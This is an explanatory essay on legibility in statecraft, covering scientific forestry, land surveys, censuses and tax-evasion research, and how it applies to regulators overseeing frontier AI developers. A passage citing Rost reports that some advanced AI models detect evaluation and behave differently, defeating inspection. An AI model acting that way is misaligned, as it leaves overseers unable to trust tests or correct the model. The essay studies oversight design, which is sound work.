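# Legibility and AI oversight: what regulators need to see and how AI activity escapes their view

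## What is legibility, and why would oversight depend on it?

In the study of government, legibility is how well an authority can find, identify, count and compare the people or activities it governs. The word took on this sense with *Seeing Like a State* (1998), in which the political scientist James C. Scott asked how rulers came to know their populations and why several of their grandest schemes ended badly. The rulers of early modern Europe knew little about their subjects' wealth, harvests, whereabouts or even names, and Scott attributes much of their clumsiness to that ignorance. Governments that want to oversee artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem, because they can't enforce a rule on powerful AI systems without knowing who is building them, on what machines, and where the systems run.

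Officials may not understand what is obvious to insiders. In a 2010 essay for Cato Unbound, Scott describes a small road between the Connecticut towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and each name gives locals the most useful fact about the road. The names are little help to an ambulance dispatcher, because several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. State maps therefore call it Route 77. The number is less informative than either name, but it identifies one road for someone who has never been there. An official without such a scheme has to rely on a local guide, and Scott adds that the guide can then manipulate the official.

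### Trees, fields and surnames

Scott's model case is the scientific forestry that officials in Prussia and Saxony developed between about 1765 and 1800. The crown wanted a steady income from timber. Foresters had been dividing each forest into as many equal plots as the trees took years to grow, and cutting one plot a year, but the income was erratic because the maps were poor and the valuable big trees were unevenly spread. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann instead had the trees counted in a surveyed sample plot. Assistants walked through it abreast, each carrying a known number of nails colour-coded for five sizes of tree, and marked every tree with the matching nail. Subtracting the leftover nails gave the number of trees of each size. Mathematicians then used the geometry of cones to calculate how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained, and checked their figures against real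 trees. Foresters could multiply each count by the volume of its standard tree, add the results, and scale up the total to estimate the whole forest's timber, and its revenue at a given price, without counting every tree.

The tables listed wood volume by tree size and age. They left out the leaves that villagers fed to cattle, the bark they used in medicines, the resin, the grazing and the game. This hardly mattered for the crown's purpose, because a chief forester could use the tables to forecast yields and plan felling from an office. Foresters later replanted the forests to suit the tables, in straight rows of a single species and age. The replanted forests grew very well for one generation and poorly after that.

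A cadastre, an official survey that ties every parcel of land to an owner and usually to a value, does for land roughly what Beckmann's nails did for trees. Early modern states mostly taxed whole communities, whose officials had reason to understate the land under cultivation and exaggerate crop losses. *The Limits of Informational Capacity* (Degrave, 2024) describes the survey that Napoleon's government began in 1807 to make the French land tax fairer. Each year officials chose one or two cantons, or small districts, in every department. Surveyors spent the first year mapping the boundaries of the communes and the next year or more mapping individual properties. Experts then valued each property, and officials used the valuations to set the land tax. The existing tax was very uneven. An 1817 progress report put the average rate at 16.6 per cent in Cantal and 10 per cent in neighbouring Haute-Loire,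 and within a single department one landowner might pay 2.4 per cent and another 50 per cent.

The map shows each parcel as a numbered outline, and the register supplies a name. Neither recorded the gleanings, rabbits and mushrooms that a wheat field also yielded. Shared rights were even harder to record. On the large Norwegian farm that Scott describes, each household owned a proportion of the farm's value rather than a particular plot, so a surveyor had no individual holdings to draw. Officials could use the register to find the person liable for tax on any piece of land and compare that person's burden with that of someone at the other end of the country. Gaps in the register make this harder. Scotland still has an old register covering 31.6 per cent of its land and a modern one covering 59.8 per cent, and the Scottish Land Commission finds in *Learning from international cadastral systems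 for transparency, tax, and valuation* that incomplete coverage significantly limits efforts to identify owners and model possible taxes.

Fixed surnames helped officials match records to people. Scott imagines a medieval English tax collector working in a population where nine in ten men shared six first names. Fixed surnames spread over centuries in Europe, but the Spanish governor of the Philippines, Narciso Clavería, tried to impose them by a single decree in November 1849. His office compiled a catalogue of names, drawn partly from plants, minerals and places, and gave each town some of its alphabetised pages, so whole towns ended up with surnames starting with the same letter. Local officials were to fill in a table of first names, surnames, ages, marital status, occupations, tribute, labour duties and exemptions, and submit changes every month. Priests and officials could no longer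 accept petitions or deeds without the official surname. Clavería expected the exercise to cost up to 20,000 pesos and bring in at least 100,000 a year.

Surnames are useful to administrators because they link a person's records across the tax roll, the court file and the property deed. But Clavería's clerks rarely recorded people's previous names, so officials could no longer trace property and tax payments from earlier years. Many local returns were incomplete or never arrived, and a census attempted in 1872 failed completely.

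### What the term covers

The four verbs in the definition describe different tasks in practice. To find an activity is to learn that it exists, and to identify it is to attach it to one responsible party. Counting requires a unit, such as Beckmann's standard tree, and comparing requires that everyone measure the unit in the same way. For a Dutch land survey of 1807, officials inspected the surveyors' instruments and fixed one scale for every map. Degrave defines legibility more loosely, as the extent of a state's information on citizens and their activities. The stricter definition is more useful for AI, because a shortage of data is seldom the problem. *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech* (Rinehart, 2024) illustrates this with Facebook, which collects a great deal about its users and sorts them into categories for advertisers. In a 2019 Pew survey, 27 per cent of users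 felt that their categories misrepresented them, and another 11 per cent had no categories.

Transparency means disclosure to the public. A confidential register that only a regulator can open may make an industry highly legible without making it transparent. An industry can also be transparent but not legible if, for example, ten companies each publish a long safety report in their own format. The public can read the reports, but an official still cannot rank the companies or be sure that there are no others.

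Interpretability is the study of how the numbers inside a model produce a particular output. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025), which uses Scott's idea to examine how AI might record human meaning at scale, likewise distinguishes legibility inside AI models from legibility within a social system. A regulator could know every developer in the country without understanding any of their models, and researchers could trace a mechanism inside a model that no authority has heard of.

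Legibility is harder to separate from surveillance, the watching of individuals. Scott concedes that delivering disability benefits and keeping watch on political enemies both require some way of mapping the population. Legibility and surveillance differ in their unit and purpose. A regulator can list the companies that train large models without recording anything users type, while a police tap on one suspect's phone doesn't produce a count of anything. But officials can use a register built for legibility to watch individuals, and AI oversight that covered individual users would involve both.

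### How a model gets made, and who keeps the records

Most of the AI systems discussed here are large neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the learned numbers it multiplies by, and a large model has many billions of them. Training sets these weights. To train a language model, a computer has the model predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of tokens. The finished weights are stored in files, and anyone who has those files can run the model and alter it. Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. Inference is running the trained model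 to get outputs.

All of this consumes compute, meaning the processing work and the chips that supply it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and a rule of thumb gives the total for a training run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Two of the six operations go into making the prediction, and four go into calculating how to adjust the weight. (Models that use only some of their weights for each token need proportionally less.) Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice would need about 475 years, and 10,000 such chips, enough to fill a building, would need about seventeen days. Inference skips the adjustment and takes about two operations per weight for each token, so the same chip could do the arithmetic for a thousand-token answer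 in about half a second.

Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of ability, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, builds a model of this kind. The records start with the chips. A firm such as Nvidia designs them and a manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan makes them. Both keep production and sales records, though the sales records may stop at the first buyer. Resellers have invoices for later sales, and customs and export-licensing offices have declarations for chips that cross a border. The chips go into a data centre, which may belong to the developer or to a cloud provider that rents out computing. The provider knows which customer used how many chips and for how long, and the electricity supplier knows how much power the site drew, but neither necessarily knows what the customer was computing. Only the developer has the full account of the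 training run, including the code, the list of data, the logs and the test results.

How a developer deploys or releases a model determines who can track its use. In internal deployment, the developer's staff use the model before customers do, or instead of them, and only the developer has usage logs. With a hosted model, users send requests over the internet to computers that the developer or its cloud provider runs. The weights stay on those computers, and the host has account details and can log each request. Businesses that build products on the hosted model keep records of their own customers, whom the developer may not know. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. The website offering the files can count downloads, but a person who has the files can copy them, fine-tune them and run them on private hardware, and the only records of that use are whatever the person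 chooses to keep.

Private parties hold nearly all of these records, apart from customs and export paperwork. What a government can see of AI therefore depends on whom it can require to report, and on whether it hears from the developer (self-reporting) or from a company that deals with the developer, such as a chip seller or cloud provider (third-party reporting). A regulator who hears only from the developer has to rely on the developer's account, as Scott's stranger relies on a single local guide.

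### See, judge, act

"Legibility is a condition of manipulation," Scott writes, using "manipulation" to mean any substantial intervention, including vaccination and conscription. Applied to regulation, this means an authority must see an activity, then judge whether it breaks a rule or poses a danger, then act on that judgment. If any step fails, the later steps can't follow. Writers on AI regulation describe much the same sequence. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME²D Model, and an Assessment of Current-State AI Regulation* (2025) divides the regulator's tools into registration and disclosure, monitoring, and enforcement, and likens them to another proposal's "observe, inspect, modify".

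Officials who lack information about a society can still act, but they act blindly. During the First World War, the tsarist government requisitioned grain and draught animals without knowing what any farm could spare. By Scott's account, it ruined some farmers while others hoarded. The economist J. Bradford DeLong, replying to Scott in Cato Unbound (2010), adds that a state cannot restrain bandits or local bosses if society is illegible to it, but he grants that a state that sees its society clearly may do terrible things of its own.

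AI may differ most from land in the middle of the chain. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, with the most advanced AI models. COMPAS is opaque because its maker treats the method as a trade secret. If the maker had to disclose it, any reviewer with statistical training could assess it. Some recent models, however, detect that they are being evaluated and behave differently, and Rost argues that full access to weights and training logs does not solve this problem. Rost was the only rater, covered only six oversight arrangements, and admits that the sample cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions. The distinction between the two kinds of opacity still holds, because a regulator may have found the model, its maker and all its files and still be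 unable to tell whether the model is safe.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) found that North Carolina already had duties in force that made the state's own AI systems visible to the state, but that provisions for people to challenge an AI-influenced decision and have it corrected were still advisory. The study drew on interviews with nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council and 49 governance documents from 19 states.

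The claim is only that seeing is necessary, so none of these breaks refutes it. Neither does Degrave's finding that the French survey did not raise land-tax revenue while it was under way. A real counterexample would be an authority that reached a demanding goal without being able to find or identify the people concerned. Seventeenth-century France comes close, because it drew much revenue from taxes on salt and tobacco, which required little or no information about anybody's land or income. But collectors still had to watch the salt, and the tax could not be adjusted to a household's ability to pay. Scott allows for such cases by saying that the more deeply an authority intervenes, the more it must know, so a ruler who only wants a few carts of grain can manage with a poor map.

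The most serious alternative to inspection for AI is probably liability law, under which injured people bring cases themselves and the state needs no register. That works where the harm is noticeable, the victim can trace it to a company, and the company can pay. If liability law, or a tax on chips at the point of sale, worked as well as inspection at preventing the dangers that worry governments, oversight of those dangers would not depend on legibility, and much of the apparatus for tracking AI would be a waste. Oversight is most likely to depend on legibility for harms that nobody could trace afterwards or that no company could compensate.

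## Does a state govern better once it can see?

The claim that oversight depends on legibility means only that an authority can't oversee what it can't see. A proposal for a new register also assumes that the authority will govern better once it has the register. Political scientists have mostly tested this second idea, usually by looking at tax revenue, since nearly every government wants tax and records how much it collects.

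### Measuring what a state knows

Lee and Zhang (2013), in *The Art of Counting the Governed*, judge a state's reach by the ages that people report to census takers. In a large population, the number of people changes smoothly from one age to the next, even after a baby boom. People who don't know their age tend to guess round numbers, mostly those ending in 0 or 5, a pattern demographers call age heaping. Lee and Zhang argue that people learn their exact age largely through contact with the state, which asks for it before they can vote or drive, issues documents that show it, and runs schools that teach the arithmetic needed to work it out.

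Suppose a census covers 1,000 adults. If everyone knew their age, about 100 people would report an age ending in each of the ten digits. Suppose instead that 220 report an age ending in 0, 180 report one ending in 5, and 75 report one ending in each of the other eight digits. The shares are then 22, 18 and 7.5 per cent, where each should be 10. The Myers index, which dates from 1940, adds up the gaps and halves the total, because a surplus at one digit is a shortage at another:

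(12 + 8 + 8 × 2.5) ÷ 2 = 20

At least a fifth of these people have given a wrong age. Real populations have more people aged 20 than 29, so even accurate answers would show too many low digits. The index corrects for this by repeating the count from ten different starting ages and adding the results. On a scale from 0 to 90, Switzerland's census of 2000 scored 0.154, France's of 2006 scored 0.315 and Sierra Leone's of 2004 scored 22.071.

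The index can miss errors. If people in their twenties prefer odd digits and people in their thirties prefer even ones, the two habits cancel out. Heaping may also come from census takers who invent ages for a village they never visited. A bigger worry is that the index partly measures schooling. Across 66 countries its correlation with literacy was −0.77, and still −0.64 after Lee and Zhang removed the effect of national income. They took this as a sign that the index works, since states provide much of the schooling, but it could equally mean that the index reflects people's arithmetic skills rather than official records. The index's correlation with birth registration, which was −0.72 across 49 countries and −0.67 with income removed, is better evidence that official papers matter.

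Another way to measure legibility is to list the institutions that a state has built to collect information. *The Lay of the Land* (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2020) does this for 85 states from 1789 onwards, using five institutions: a regular and reliable census, statistical yearbooks, a civil register, a population register and a statistical agency. Brambor and colleagues count only what the state puts in because, as they explain in a 2016 draft, many measures of state strength include outcomes such as crime or tax evasion, and using those measures to explain outcomes is circular.

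Under their strict definition, a modern census must cover everyone in a defined territory at a specified time and record each person separately. Denmark-Norway's 1769 count does not qualify, because the parishes supplied only summary figures, but Denmark's 1787 census does. An official can use a total to estimate how many soldiers a province could supply, but needs a list of individuals to find them.

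The weakness of this approach is that an office can exist without anyone using its output. Vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer (2023) note in *No taxation without informational foundation* that one part of the index records when a country first had a statistical agency, even if the government later abolished it.

### Better information goes with more tax

For a 2017 article, Lee and Zhang reversed the Myers index so that a higher score meant greater legibility, then compared it with tax and public services. The main results here come from Knowt's *Lee, Zhang*, a set of study notes on the article. The tax comparison used 399 observations of provinces in 12 countries, including India, Mexico and Turkey. Where legibility was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher, income tax revenue was between 0.10 and 0.32 standard deviations higher, depending on the model. Another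 comparison covered up to 111 countries. For Kenya in the 2000s, it implies that a one-standard-deviation rise in legibility goes with about 17 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births and an adult literacy rate about 11 percentage points higher. The literacy result deserves less weight because Lee and Zhang had earlier used literacy to validate the index. They described the findings as suggestive rather than causal.

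Vom Hau and colleagues used the same scores to study national taxation from 1980 to 2010, usually with 40 to 60 countries in each decade. They controlled for income per head, democracy, population density and rough terrain. One additional standard deviation of legibility was associated with extra tax revenue equal to 3.1 per cent of GDP. For a country that collects 15 per cent of GDP in tax, that would be about a fifth more revenue.

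The breakdown by type of tax fits the theory less well. Direct taxes, such as those on income and land, should need the most information about the payer. But they accounted for only 1.0 point of the difference, compared with 2.1 points for indirect taxes, such as those on sales and imports. For personal income tax alone, the researchers found no statistically significant link. They suggest that this tax raises too little in much of the developing world for a link to show, and that many governments have cut its rates since the 1980s.

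Vom Hau and colleagues then examined whether information came before taxation in nineteenth-century Chile and Argentina. Chile's census of the 1830s reached only about half of its administrative units, and the census director advised adding 10 per cent to the population figures. A land survey in the same decade registered about 12,000 rural properties. The government formally opened a statistics office in 1847, and for the census of 1854 it received information from every unit within six months. By the 1870s it had valued more than 43,000 properties. A survey completed in 1874 was the first to cover urban property, and a tax on such property followed in 1878. Internal taxes, which exclude customs duties, grew almost forty-fold between 1840 and 1875. Chilean landowners had feared that the state would use the statistics to tax them, but by the late 1860s they wanted the statistics because better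 figures made commodity prices more predictable.

In Argentina, trade taxes supplied 83 to 93 per cent of Buenos Aires province's revenue from the 1820s to the 1850s. The national government got better at collecting information from the 1860s, and vom Hau and colleagues trace a gradual move towards taxes that depend on knowing more about the payer.

The order of events supports their argument, but Chile also had several commodity booms in these decades and won two wars, so it is hard to say how much of the forty-fold increase came from better information. When nitrate exports boomed, the Chilean government abolished its new taxes on urban property, inheritance and income, although it presumably still knew who owned what. This is also a problem for the idea that better information leads to more taxation. Vom Hau and colleagues picked Chile and Argentina as two of the earliest and more successful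 states to emerge from colonial rule, so their cases can't show how often governments build registers and get little from them.

### The French land survey

Napoleon's land survey should have been a favourable case, because France already had a very centralised government. Degrave used digitised maps to work out when surveyors reached each of 2,697 cantons, 93 per cent of the total, between 1807 and 1845. Land-tax figures for those years exist only for whole departments, so Degrave compared changes in tax receipts between departments where the survey moved quickly and those where it moved slowly. The comparison is valid only if receipts in the two groups would have followed similar paths without the survey. Degrave couldn't test this formally, but receipts in the two groups had followed similar paths before the survey began.

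*The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), the journal version of the study, reports that the survey did not raise total revenue and reduced it in the short run. Collection did not become more professional or less heavy-handed either. Tax collectors in surveyed departments were as likely to be local men as those elsewhere, and the state spent as much there as in other departments on soldiers lodged with late payers until they paid. The departmental figures could hide local gains, but Degrave doubts that these were large.

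Most of the explanation is political. By the time Napoleon fell in 1814, surveyors had covered about a third of France. Under the restored Bourbon monarchy, communes whose taxes the survey had raised complained and got the increases cancelled. Royalists disliked the project, partly because they thought it confirmed the Revolution's confiscations of land, and the government cut its funding. A law of 1821 then made the survey optional, passed the cost to the departments and let local landowners do the valuations, which came close to self-reporting. The law also limited the survey to evening out taxes within each commune, so officials stopped trying to correct differences between communes. Surveyors had still mapped every commune by 1846.

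Meanwhile, indirect taxes rose from about 20 per cent of ordinary revenue to around 60 per cent from the 1820s, and politicians defended a low, fixed land tax as a protection for rural producers. Because the government had decided not to raise the land tax, it had little use for a better record of who could pay more.

Revenue is also a slightly unfair test of this survey, whose stated purpose was to make taxes fairer. Officials divided the tax among places from the top down, so better valuations would first have changed each owner's share. The survey may therefore have made taxes fairer within communes without bringing in more money, but Degrave has no direct measure of whether neighbours ended up paying similar rates.

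Degrave did find a later gain in tax revenue where the central government had run the survey. Degrave compared neighbouring communes on either side of a boundary, one in a canton surveyed before the 1821 law and the other in a canton surveyed after it. In 1881, about 35 years after the survey ended, the communes with the centralised survey paid roughly 3.5 per cent more direct tax per head. Degrave suggests that landowners may have found an outsider's valuation fairer and paid more willingly. However, these communes also tended to be closer to administrative capitals and to have more people and less forest. Degrave adjusted for these differences but can't rule out others. The comparison is also between two kinds of survey, so it doesn't show whether either raised more tax than no survey would have.

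The maps had other uses. Five years after the centralised survey reached a canton, its communes were 3.6 per cent more likely to have received approval for a public building project. In the 28 departments with suitable records, the survey was also associated with more leasing and sale of common land. Degrave found no clear effect on economic development, whether measured by town populations, the number of banks or, much later, farm size.

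### Do strong states simply keep better records?

A government with loyal officials, passable roads and courts that people obey can easily hold a census and collect tax. Good censuses and high revenue would then go together even if tax collectors never used the census. Brambor and colleagues make the related point that collecting good information requires a state to reach across its whole territory.

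Vom Hau and colleagues reply that the early statistics offices in Chile and Argentina were cheap. They employed a handful of officials, gave much of the work to existing provincial administrators and borrowed the Catholic Church's records of births and deaths. The age data also suggest that a state doesn't need to be rich to keep accurate records of its people. By Lee and Zhang's figures, China in 1982 and Rwanda in 1991 were slightly poorer than Pakistan in 1973 but recorded ages far more accurately. But the low cost doesn't settle whether better information helps a state govern, because a state that gets a return from every district within six months already has administrators who follow instructions, and they could also help it collect taxes.

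The best solution to this problem is to study a state that learned more without first becoming stronger. Garfias and Sellars, in *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024), study such a case in colonial Mexico. Rulers who can't see what a district produces often leave local elites to run it, and those elites keep part of the revenue and much of the control. Once rulers can see more, they can check on the elites, and replacing them with their own officials becomes more attractive. They then need to watch the new officials, which gives them a reason to pay for censuses and tax offices. On this account, information strengthens the state, which then gathers more information. According to Degrave, the study finds a large effect on both centralisation and revenue. Degrave adds that the new information in Mexico did not come from a deliberate state effort to collect it. The result may therefore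 not carry over to a register that a government decides to build, such as one for AI.

### What information needs beside it

The Mexican case also limits the claim that information is necessary. Rulers who left districts to local elites still governed them to some extent, and Buenos Aires lived for decades mostly on trade taxes, much as France had relied on its salt tax. A central government needed a list of its people only if it wanted to tax them according to what they owned or stop depending on the elites. This fits Scott's view that deeper intervention requires more knowledge.

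Information alone does not make a state govern better, as the French survey showed. Sources disagree about whether it helped in Sweden. Lee and Zhang cite the land survey that began there in 1628 as a case of legibility helping a state enforce its rules, but a history of land surveys quoted by Degrave concludes that officials never used it directly to revise taxes. *The Great Revenue Divergence* argues that the ability to gather information cannot by itself explain why some states came to collect so much more revenue than others.

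A state needs staff who can turn records into usable information. In 1869 Chile created statistics inspectors, who travelled the country training local employees and making their methods uniform. Local figures became more timely and consistent in the early 1870s. A state also needs the legal power to act on what it learns. The French survey lost much of its effect when communes got their tax increases cancelled, although the valuations behind them still existed. Besley and Persson reach a compatible result from economic theory in *The Origins of State Capacity* (2009). They treat a state's legal capacity and its capacity to tax as complements, so investment in one makes the other more worthwhile, and find that political stability encourages both.

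Stability matters most when a survey takes a long time. In the duchy of Milan, surveyors began work in 1720 and mapped almost 2,400 parishes in about three years, as Gesher Galicia's *The Habsburg Cadastral Survey and Map Initiative* recounts. Valuing the land took longer. War broke out when the work was nearly complete, the emperor who had ordered the survey died, and the survey became law only in 1760. The French survey lasted through several changes of regime. Some governments will also meet resistance from the people they want to record, and central control doesn't always overcome it. Kienitz (2024), in *Between State and Democracy*, describes how local assemblies in imperial Russia added to the state's capacity, whereas the French law of 1821 had weakened a survey by handing it to local landowners.

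A register of frontier AI developers would be far shorter than a list of every field in France, so a government could finish it well before the next change of regime. The government would still need officials who could use the reports. If developers assessed their own models, the register would have the same main weakness as the later French survey, in which landowners valued the land that the state meant to tax.

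## How do people and firms avoid being seen, and which reports are hard to evade?

After 1821, a French landowner who helped to value the fields in his own commune could try to lower his tax by arguing for a lower valuation. Other people have gone to far more trouble to stay out of the records. Evasion takes six main forms: moving away, hiding, splitting an activity so that each part stays below a legal threshold, relabelling it as something the rule doesn't cover, shifting to a figure that nobody checks, and filing false or empty reports. Some of these can be legal, and economists usually call the legal methods "avoidance" and the illegal ones "evasion", but an authority loses sight of the activity either way.

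### Moving away and hiding

Scott's *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) describes evasion across the highlands of mainland Southeast Asia, a region of about 2.5 million square kilometres that some scholars call Zomia. Scott argues that many hill peoples descend from people who left the valley kingdoms to escape taxes, forced labour, conscription and slavery. He says distance protected them because a kingdom could not extract grain or labour from more than about 300 kilometres beyond its court.

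Some crops could help people hide from tax collectors, and Scott sees the choice of such crops as partly a defence against the state. Wet rice was easy to tax. It supports roughly ten times as many people on the same area as rice grown on cleared and burned hillsides, so the taxpayers lived close together. A cartload of it is also worth more and keeps better than a cartload of potatoes or cassava. Because it ripens above ground at a predictable time, officials could take their share at harvest, or burn the ripe crop to punish a village. Cassava grows underground, and a farmer can leave it there until the family needs it, so there is no full granary to inspect.

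The historian Victor Lieberman, in *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia?* (2010), doubts much of Scott's evidence. He found no Burmese-language sources in Scott's notes, and only four citations to a translated collection of more than 10,000 royal orders. Some migrants in Scott's examples were leaving China rather than a Southeast Asian kingdom, and others were moving from one hill district to another. The 300-kilometre limit also looks doubtful, because Burmese kings obtained large rice levies from 700 kilometres away. *Zomia reconsidered* (2010), a summary of the dispute, quotes Lieberman's verdict that outside central Vietnam there is "a rather limited record of displacement and flight".

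Lieberman's comparison with Borneo is a stronger objection to Scott's argument about hiding. Highlanders there also moved their fields and spoke many different languages, but they had no predatory lowland state around them. Habits that Scott reads as defences can therefore arise without anything to defend against. Lieberman accepts that some people fled labour service in Upper Burma, but it is much less certain how much of highland life such flight explains.

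A state may also choose not to look. *Standoffish states*, a reply to Scott, argues that governments often standardise one part of the population while keeping their distance from another. An official who finds a gap in the records therefore can't assume that someone was trying to avoid being seen. Similarly, a company that runs its computers abroad may be avoiding a regulator or may just want cheap electricity.

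### Forty-nine employees

Many laws exempt small firms, which gives firms a reason to be small or to look small. In France, an employer that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, form a health and safety committee and start a profit-sharing plan, among other duties.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used French tax records from 1995 to 2007 to study how firms responded. Normally the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. French manufacturing had a bulge just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50, while the United States had no such bulge. French firms just below 50 were also more likely to stay the same size, with 12 per cent of those with 49 employees having exactly 49 two years running, compared with 4 per cent of those with 47.

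A firm can stay under the threshold by dividing its staff between two companies, hiring more slowly or misstating its size. Any of these would produce a surplus of firms with 49 employees. Garicano and colleagues mostly found slower hiring. Firms just below the threshold were unusually productive for their size, as expected if some would otherwise have grown. They estimated that the duties acted like a 2.3 per cent tax on labour and cost France 3.4 per cent of GDP, assuming that French wages do not fall easily.

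Their main headcounts, however, came from the firms' own tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce...*, recounted the staff using payroll declarations, which list every employee's dates and hours. Employers risk heavy fines for getting these wrong. The spike at 49 employees disappeared in the new count.

They then compared the two figures firm by firm. Only 10 to 20 per cent of firms had declared the right number, so much of the error was probably carelessness. But carelessness would not explain why the share of firms that understated their size jumped from about 50 to about 70 per cent at the threshold. Understating by one employee also became much more common at 50 employees, understating by two at 51, and so on, so that the declared figure was 49 each time.

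Firms risked little by misstating their headcount on the tax return. The figure has no direct effect on tax, so tax inspectors have no reason to check it, and labour inspectors work from other definitions of size. Yet it is often the only public figure, and a trade union looking for firms that ought to have a works council has to rely on it. In practice, firms took on the duty to have a council when they declared 50 employees, whatever their true number. The share of firms that had a council, or were trying to elect one, rose from around 25 to 60 per cent when declared size passed 49.

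The two teams disagree about what the payroll data show. Garicano and colleagues also checked payroll headcounts and still found a jump at 50 employees, though a weaker one. They say their cost estimate rests mainly on a shortage of firms at all sizes above the threshold. Askenazy and colleagues found no break in the year-end payroll headcount. Slow hiring can't easily explain why firms with 52 employees would so often declare only 49, so false figures probably account for most of the spike, though some firms may still have held back from growing.

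When many firms report figures just under a limit, an authority can detect the cluster statistically, without auditing anyone. But the cluster only stands out against a smooth distribution, which takes thousands of firms to produce. A rule that applied to ten AI developers would yield too few reports for this, so the regulator would have to examine each company that reported a figure just under the limit.

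The French headcounts also show how relabelling works. The tax return leaves out temporary workers because an agency employs them. A factory that replaces ten employees with ten agency workers therefore reports ten fewer people, although the same number work there. French labour law counts agency workers towards the threshold of 50, but the payroll records list them under the agency, so even the count by Askenazy and colleagues misses them. The factory's total can be too low even if every entry in the records is true.

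### When does cheating pay?

Suppose a taxpayer hides income on which the tax would be 100 dollars. If the authority doesn't notice, the taxpayer pays nothing. If it does, the taxpayer pays the 100 dollars and a fine. Let p be the chance of detection and f the fine as a share of the tax evaded. The cheat then pays 100 × p(1 + f) dollars on average, while an honest taxpayer pays 100, so evading pays if

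p(1 + f) < 1

If the chance of detection, p, is 2 per cent and the fine, f, is half the evaded tax, then p(1 + f) is 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.03, so someone who evades 100 dollars of tax pays 3 dollars on average. At that rate of detection, the fine would have to be 49 times the tax before evading cost as much on average as paying. If the fine stayed at half the tax, the authority would have to catch two evaders in three.

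Third-party reporting raises p. When an employer sends wage figures straight to the tax authority, a computer can compare them with the worker's return, and p comes close to 1. With the same fine, p(1 + f) is then about 1.5, so a worker who evades 100 dollars of tax can expect to pay about 150. If detection were certain, cheating would gain nothing even without a fine.

This reasoning goes back to a 1972 model of tax evasion by the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo. The model is known to predict far more cheating than tax authorities find, because audits are rare and fines are modest in most rich countries. Many researchers concluded that people pay out of duty, patriotism or shame. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) suggested that the earlier work had used the wrong probability of detection. The audit rate is a poor measure of that probability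 for a worker whose employer has already reported every payment.

They also added a term to the condition. Someone who hides a little more income may draw attention to everything already hidden. If e is the percentage by which the chance of detection rises when the hidden amount grows by 1 per cent, a taxpayer gains from hiding more only while

p(1 + f)(1 + e) < 1

With p at 0.02 and f at 0.5, the taxpayer should stop hiding more income once e reaches about 32, which means that hiding 1 per cent more would raise the chance of detection from 2 to roughly 2.65 per cent. Few audit systems are that sensitive over most of their range. But the chance of detection rises very steeply when someone has already hidden all the income that only they report and starts to hide wages. The model therefore predicts a lot of cheating on self-reported income and very little on the rest.

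### The Danish audits

Kleven and colleagues tested this with the Danish tax authority on about 42,800 people. The authority chose half of them at random and audited every item on the returns they filed in 2007, without warning them or telling them about the study. It did not audit the other half, even where a return would normally have led to an audit. The audits took up 21 per cent of the authority's audit resources for the year.

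The auditors found that people had evaded tax on 0.3 per cent of their third-party-reported income and 37 per cent of their self-reported income. Third parties reported 95 per cent of all income, so the rounded figures give an overall rate of

0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 37% ≈ 2.1%

Self-reported income made up 5 per cent of total income but accounted for 87 per cent of the evasion that auditors detected. The audits put the overall evasion rate at 1.8 per cent. The rate calculated from income shares is sensitive to the self-reported share, and it comes to about the same figure if that share is 4 per cent instead of 5.

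The 37 per cent rate is high partly because it divides evasion by net self-reported income, which is small because gains and losses almost cancel. If one counts only positive items, such as earnings and dividends, the rates are 15.8 per cent for self-reported income and 0.2 per cent for third-party-reported income. The true gap may be wider, because auditors find only evasion that leaves a trace, and self-reported income leaves fewer traces. American officials used to multiply the evasion their audits found by 3.28 to allow for what they had missed.

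The researchers did not randomly assign whose income a third party would report. Self-employed people self-report a much larger share of their income than employees do, and they might also be more willing to cheat. But third parties report some self-employment income too, for example when a firm reports its payments to a contractor. Evasion was 0.9 per cent on that income, against 11.6 per cent on the income that the self-employed reported themselves. A difference in character between the self-employed and everyone else can't explain that gap. Social factors such as age, marriage and church membership also predicted little once the researchers accounted for how much income a person self-reported.

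The next year the authority sent letters to randomly chosen employees in both groups. Some letters promised an audit and others gave a 50 per cent chance of one. People who got a letter were more likely to raise the income on the return the authority had filled in for them, and the promise of an audit had more effect than the 50 per cent chance. People the authority had audited the year before also reported more, and nearly all of the increase was in self-reported income. Both results fit the model, in which extra audits matter only for income that nobody but the taxpayer reports.

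In the Danish audits, self-employed people's reported incomes clustered at the point where the top tax rate began, with almost five times as many people there as just to either side. After auditors corrected the returns, the cluster was smaller but still there, so false figures explained only part of it. The cluster was even larger for income from shares, and the corrections hardly changed it. Tax inspectors attributed this to owners of private companies, who can legally choose how large a dividend to pay themselves. A regulator who sees companies clustered just below a limit therefore can't tell whether any of them has broken a rule without checking.

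### What the firms in Ecuador did

Ecuador's tax authority also collected third-party information but hardly used it before 2011. Firms that wanted to deduct their purchases had to name each supplier, so the authority could add up what a firm's customers said they had bought from it, then add card sales, customs data and bank records. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied what happened when the authority sent almost 8,000 notices to firms whose declared revenue fell short of this total, asking them to correct their returns.

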